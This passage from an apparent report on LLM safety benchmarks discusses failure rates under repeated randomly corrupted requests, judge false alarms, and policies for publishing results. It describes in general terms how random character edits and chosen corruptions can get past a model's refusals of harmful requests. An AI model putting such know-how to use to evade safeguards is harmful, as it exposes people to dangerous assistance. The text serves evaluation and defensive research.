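A mean over corruptions estimates how often a model fails when it receives one randomly damaged request. Someone might instead want to know how likely the model is to fail at least once in many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is

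1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Both numbers are correct for the same model. The 1% helps predict how many accidental failures to expect across many users, and the 63% applies to repeated attempts.

But attempts on one request are rarely independent, because the subject and wording stay the same. In Larsen's tests, the model's label often changed for requests about copyrighted material and hardly ever for those about self-harm. The next table shows three invented models, each with an average failure rate of 1% across 100 requests. In these models, each request has its own failure rate, and repeated attempts on it are independent given that rate.

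| How failures are spread over requests | Failed at least once in 1 draw | In 10 draws | In 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Ten requests fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One request always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

After 100 draws, the expected share of requests that have failed at least once ranges from 1% to 63%. The average can't distinguish these models, so a benchmark that reports on repeated attempts has to run those attempts and record the results for each request.

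Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge independently flags 2% of its safe replies. With 25 replies per request, the judge will flag at least one reply for about 40% of requests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on generating many replies had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Human checks of flagged replies are therefore especially important when a single flag counts as failure.

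Even a low failure rate over many random attempts gives no guarantee against someone who chooses the input. If a model fails to refuse 10 of 1,000 possible damaged versions of a request, random damage produces a failure 1% of the time, but a person who knows one of those ten can use it every time. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* that random character edits can substantially raise the chance that a harmful request eventually succeeds.

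### How much to publish

A chart of refusal rates by model, corruption, severity level and type of harm would help developers find what to repair, but it would also show people who want to misuse a model which corruptions to try. This is less of a problem for ImageNet-C, where a published weakness usually means that a classifier mislabels foggy photographs.

| Release | What the public gets | Main benefit | Main cost |
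|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Requests, replies, code and every curve | Anyone can check or repeat the work | Reveals weak points, and developers can train on the test |
| Aggregated | Averages over models, harms or corruptions | Shows general trends with less risk | Can hide where a particular model fails |
| Restricted | A summary, with the details going to approved reviewers | Allows independent checks of sensitive results | The public has to trust the reviewers |

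Averaging across models is a particular problem when each model fails only at certain corruption levels. Suppose three models each refuse 95% of harmful requests, except that refusal drops to 60% at level 2 for one model, level 3 for another and level 4 for the last. Their average is about 83% at all three levels. A chart of these averages would show a mild, steady weakness that none of the models has, and it would hide the drops that the benchmark was designed to find.

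For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade for each model, but they report results by type of harm only as averages over all eight models. Only authorised reviewers can examine the altered requests, the attack code and the judge's exact configuration. Because nobody can take back a published result, they based each decision about what to publish on the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. All eight models have publicly downloadable weights, so a developer can't fix every copy after a weakness becomes known.

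Maple and colleagues plan to publish more detail on some of the most dangerous subjects than on others. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all the models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each model, because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They will wait until they can attach margins of error, which the current judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the 24 original requests per category don't allow.

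Programs that add blur or typing errors are already public, so there is little reason to hide ordinary corruptions themselves. The sensitive information is which settings make a particular model comply with which requests. Researchers could publish each model's comprehension curve and all the matched benign requests, along with refusal and compliance curves averaged over types of harm. They would share the results for individual harmful requests only with the developer and independent reviewers. The published curves would still reveal roughly how severe a corruption must be to weaken a model's refusals, so researchers should give the developer time to fix a serious failure before publishing them.
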